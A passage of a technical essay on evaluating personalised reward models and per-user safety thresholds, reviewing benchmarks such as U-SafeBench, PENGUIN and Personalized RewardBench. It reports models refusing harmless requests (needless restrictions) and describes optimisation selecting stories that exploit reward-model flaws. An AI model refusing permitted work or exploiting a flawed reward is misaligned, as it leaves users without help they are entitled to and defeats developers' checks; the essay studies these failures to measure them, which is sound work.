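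The correction can also delete a small minority's objections. Suppose that 10% of raters consistently object to a comment and that p is 5%, so 14% of the labels are objections. The correction recovers the 10% if it uses the right value of p, but leaves no objections if it uses an estimate of 16%. Such an error is quite possible, because two ways of estimating the average p for the toxicity data gave 12% and 16%. A developer who knows who gave each label should use each rater's own answers instead.

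In the follow-up paper *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) modelled each rater separately and let practitioners choose a "jury" of raters whose predicted labels decided each case. The practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. A test against majority labels would probably count many of those changes as errors.

### Straddling pairs and sample sizes

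To report straddling pairs separately, a developer has to know roughly where each person's threshold lies. The developer should estimate it from labels that aren't used in the test. Otherwise, a mistaken answer can shift the estimated threshold and then seem to confirm it.

Random test sets contain few of these pairs. In the running example, four pairs in six straddle the minority's threshold.

| In 1,000 random labels | Minority of 10% | Minority of 1% |
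|---|---|---|
| Labels from the minority | 100 | 10 |
| Labels on its straddling pairs | 67 | 7 |
| Error rate still plausible after a perfect score | Up to 4.4% | Up to 35% |

The last row gives 95% upper limits on the error rate. A model that gets all seven pairs right might still be wrong roughly a third of the time.

Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 straddling pairs, which requires 3,750 random labels for a 10% minority and 37,500 for a 1% minority. Real data usually contain fewer straddling pairs than the example. When a language model seldom writes severe responses, perhaps 2% of pairs straddle the threshold, and 1,000 random labels contain about two such pairs from a 10% minority.

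Finding members of the minority first is much more efficient. If a developer asks 250 people a few accept-or-refuse questions, about 25 of them should belong to a 10% minority, and ten straddling pairs each would provide the 250 labels. But a model with the wrong threshold for someone tends to get many of that person's pairs wrong, so the labels are not independent. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.3, the 250 labels are equivalent to about 68 independent ones, so recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people more questions.

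A developer can also collect matched cases, in which two people with different thresholds judge the same pair and choose differently. A reward model that makes the same prediction for both people is right about exactly one of them, so it scores 50% however small the minority is. A higher score is evidence that the model personalises its predictions.

The size of the score gap is worth reporting along with the order, because it affects how often the trained model writes the severe story. If the starting model writes both stories equally often and β = 1, the trained model writes the severe story 48% of the time when the mild one scores 0.1 points higher, and 1% of the time when the mild one scores 4.6 points higher. The gap can also reveal overconfidence like that of the classifier trained on HateXplain's majority labels at the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive".

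None of this covers people who never became raters, including sensitive people who avoided the task. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) points out that training models to match the distribution of raters' answers assumes the raters resemble the eventual users.

### The graded-rewrite test

A model can correctly order pairs that straddle a threshold without having learned the threshold, because a reward that falls steadily with gore also ranks the milder story higher. To see the shape of the reward, the developer rewrites one story at 21 levels of severity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, keeping the plot, length and writing quality as similar as possible. The reward model then scores every version for each person, and the developer plots the scores against severity.

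The plot should show whether the score drops and whether the drop occurs at the threshold implied by the person's own labels. To measure how abrupt the drop is, the developer can find the tenth of the severity scale where the score falls most and calculate what share of the total drop occurs there.

| Shape of the reward | Share of the drop in the steepest tenth |
|---|---|
| Sudden step | 100% |
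| S-shaped curve, k = 100 | 99% |
| Five shared features, threshold at 0.5 | About 50% |
| Drop of 6 at a maximum slope of 20 | 33% |
| S-shaped curve, k = 10 | 25% |
| Straight slope | 10% |

The pooled reward in the running example may show no drop for anyone. It might even keep rising with severity, because severity and quality rose together in its training data. A drop for someone who has no threshold is also an error. If the developer wrote a sharp cutoff into the model, the drop will be abrupt by design, so the useful result is where it occurs.

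The developer should calculate the share for each person and story before averaging. Suppose a model has a perfect step for one reader, but errors in the severity of the rewrites shift the step from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.05. The share is 100% in each story's plot but only 68% in a plot of the average scores. Averaging across people with different thresholds blurs the step even more.

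Rewriting can also change things unrelated to severity. As a control, the developer can paraphrase each version while keeping its severity the same. If paraphrasing changes the score by as much as the supposed drop, the plot is weak evidence of a threshold. The PluriHarms researchers selected their prompts from a larger graded set, which would suit this test.

With this method, raters don't have to read the most upsetting versions, because only the reward model scores them. People still need to check the severity of a sample of rewrites, but those who tolerate such material can volunteer for that.

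### Violations and needless restrictions

A reward model that always favours the milder story gets every pair that straddles the minority's threshold right for the minority and wrong for the majority. A developer should therefore count both how often the model favours a response past a person's limit and how often it penalises one that person would have accepted. SafeCRS similarly reports violations alongside the share of wanted titles that its system found.

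*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which measures both kinds of error in language models. It has 1,507 requests that would be risky to fulfil for a user with a particular medical condition or criminal record, such as a pregnant user's order for beer. Another 429 requests come from users with harmless profiles. The safety score is the share of risky requests that a model refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless requests that it fulfils.

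The 18 models averaged 18.6% for safety and 81.6% for helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest, scoring 63.8% for safety and 69.5% for helpfulness. When the researchers asked it to write down what to avoid for the user before answering, those scores rose to 83.5% and 74.6%. These models are at least about two years old, so the results are more useful for judging the test than for judging current systems.

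In and colleagues combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. But a model that refused half of all requests at random would score 50, beating 16 of the 18 models. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative. Gemma 2 27B refused 17% of the risky requests and 38% of the harmless ones, so its refusals may have had little to do with the profiles, although the two sets may also contain different mixes of requests.

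The bigger limitation is that U-SafeBench assigns limits by condition. If someone with depression asks for the ingredients of a margarita, the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. Some people with depression would call that refusal a needless restriction, but the test does not include their own labels. The model also receives the profile directly, so the results do not show whether it could work out anyone's limits from past choices.

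PENGUIN, which Wu, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), tests models' advice. It has 14,000 scenarios, half based on Reddit posts and half synthetic, each with a profile of the user's age, health, emotional state and other attributes. In one scenario, a student who has a history of self-harm and has just been through a painful breakup asks whether the model believes in an afterlife. A philosophical answer would suit most people but may not suit this student.

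GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 5 on empathy, sensitivity to risk and fit with the user's situation. Its grades agreed fairly well with people's on 350 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.69). The average grade rose from 2.79 to 4.00 when models could see the profiles. Some of this gain comes from the test's design, because one of the three grades rewards tailoring the response to the profile.

Averaging the grades also lets strengths make up for a violation. A response that misses the risk entirely but gets top marks for empathy and fit would average 3.7, higher than the 3.3 for a response graded 4, 3 and 3. For someone with a veto, the developer needs to count failures separately. PENGUIN has no grade for needless caution either.

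*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a threshold. It includes about 2,900 cases in which a small change to the user's profile should change the decision to allow or refuse a request. Four experts checked 200 of them and rated the decision as high quality in 172 and highly sensitive to the profile in 158. However, GPT-4o wrote most of the cases, so the "right" decisions again don't come from people with those profiles.

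Personal information can also make a model too permissive, because harmless background about a user can make a harmful request look legitimate. PS-Bench, from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), tests for this by giving a model memories of earlier, harmless conversations with a user and then sending it harmful requests. A developer who intends personal settings only to tighten shared limits should run the same requests with and without the personal history and check that the history never turns a refusal into compliance.

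### Personalized RewardBench

Unlike the benchmarks above, which test language models, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and each with about five criteria for what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and a reward model has to score the first higher.

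The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the person's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the pairs themselves are clear.

The models in the main test received no information about the person, so their scores measure how far personal criteria overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Human raters also scored the preferred responses 0.3 to 0.7 points higher out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so these responses were somewhat better in general. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of common function words scored 61% to 65%, although it had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark. Ma and colleagues take this result as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but some of the reward models scored lower than the classifier.

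They also trained several reward models with and without a profile of the user. The table gives average accuracy across the three subjects.

| Method | 3-billion-parameter model, no profile | With profile | 8-billion-parameter model, no profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

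Among these methods, Bradley-Terry was best with the smaller model and VPL with the larger one, so the results depend on more than the choice of method. This is also a poor test of the personalised methods. VPL and PAL normally learn about a person from several comparisons, but here each person has only one question, so the researchers adapted both to use a written profile instead.

The benchmark does not test thresholds either, so a reward model could do very well on it and still misplace every threshold. Each person's two responses either meet the criteria or avoid them, with no graded steps in between, and the criteria mostly describe what someone wants from an answer rather than what they would refuse.

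### Testing the trained model's outputs

A reward model that passes every test on existing responses can still fail in use, because optimisation selects for responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 2% of a language model's stories cross a reader's threshold in a way the reward model misses, and it gives those stories very high scores. If the system writes one story per request, the reader gets one of them 2% of the time. If it writes 16 and returns the one with the highest score, this happens 28% of the time.

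Ma and colleagues used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored how well the outputs met each person's criteria. The average score was 0.136 without a reward model. Picking the best of 16 with one of the six, InternLM2-20B, raised it to 0.179, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model lowered it to 0.077. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It still shows that a reward model can help with light optimisation but do harm with heavier optimisation.

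They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts results in use, but the evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both figures were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation must be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best outputs in both tests.

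A developer has to test the final system directly. For each group of people with similar thresholds, the developer can generate stories from the same prompts before and after training and compare how often the stories cross that group's limits. Neither the reward model nor the severity model used in training should judge the stories, because a story that exploits a flaw in either one would pass. Independent raters can measure the severity of a sample, focusing on the stories with the highest rewards. Starting from short descriptions, people from the minority can then say which stories they would refuse and which acceptable ones they feel are missing.
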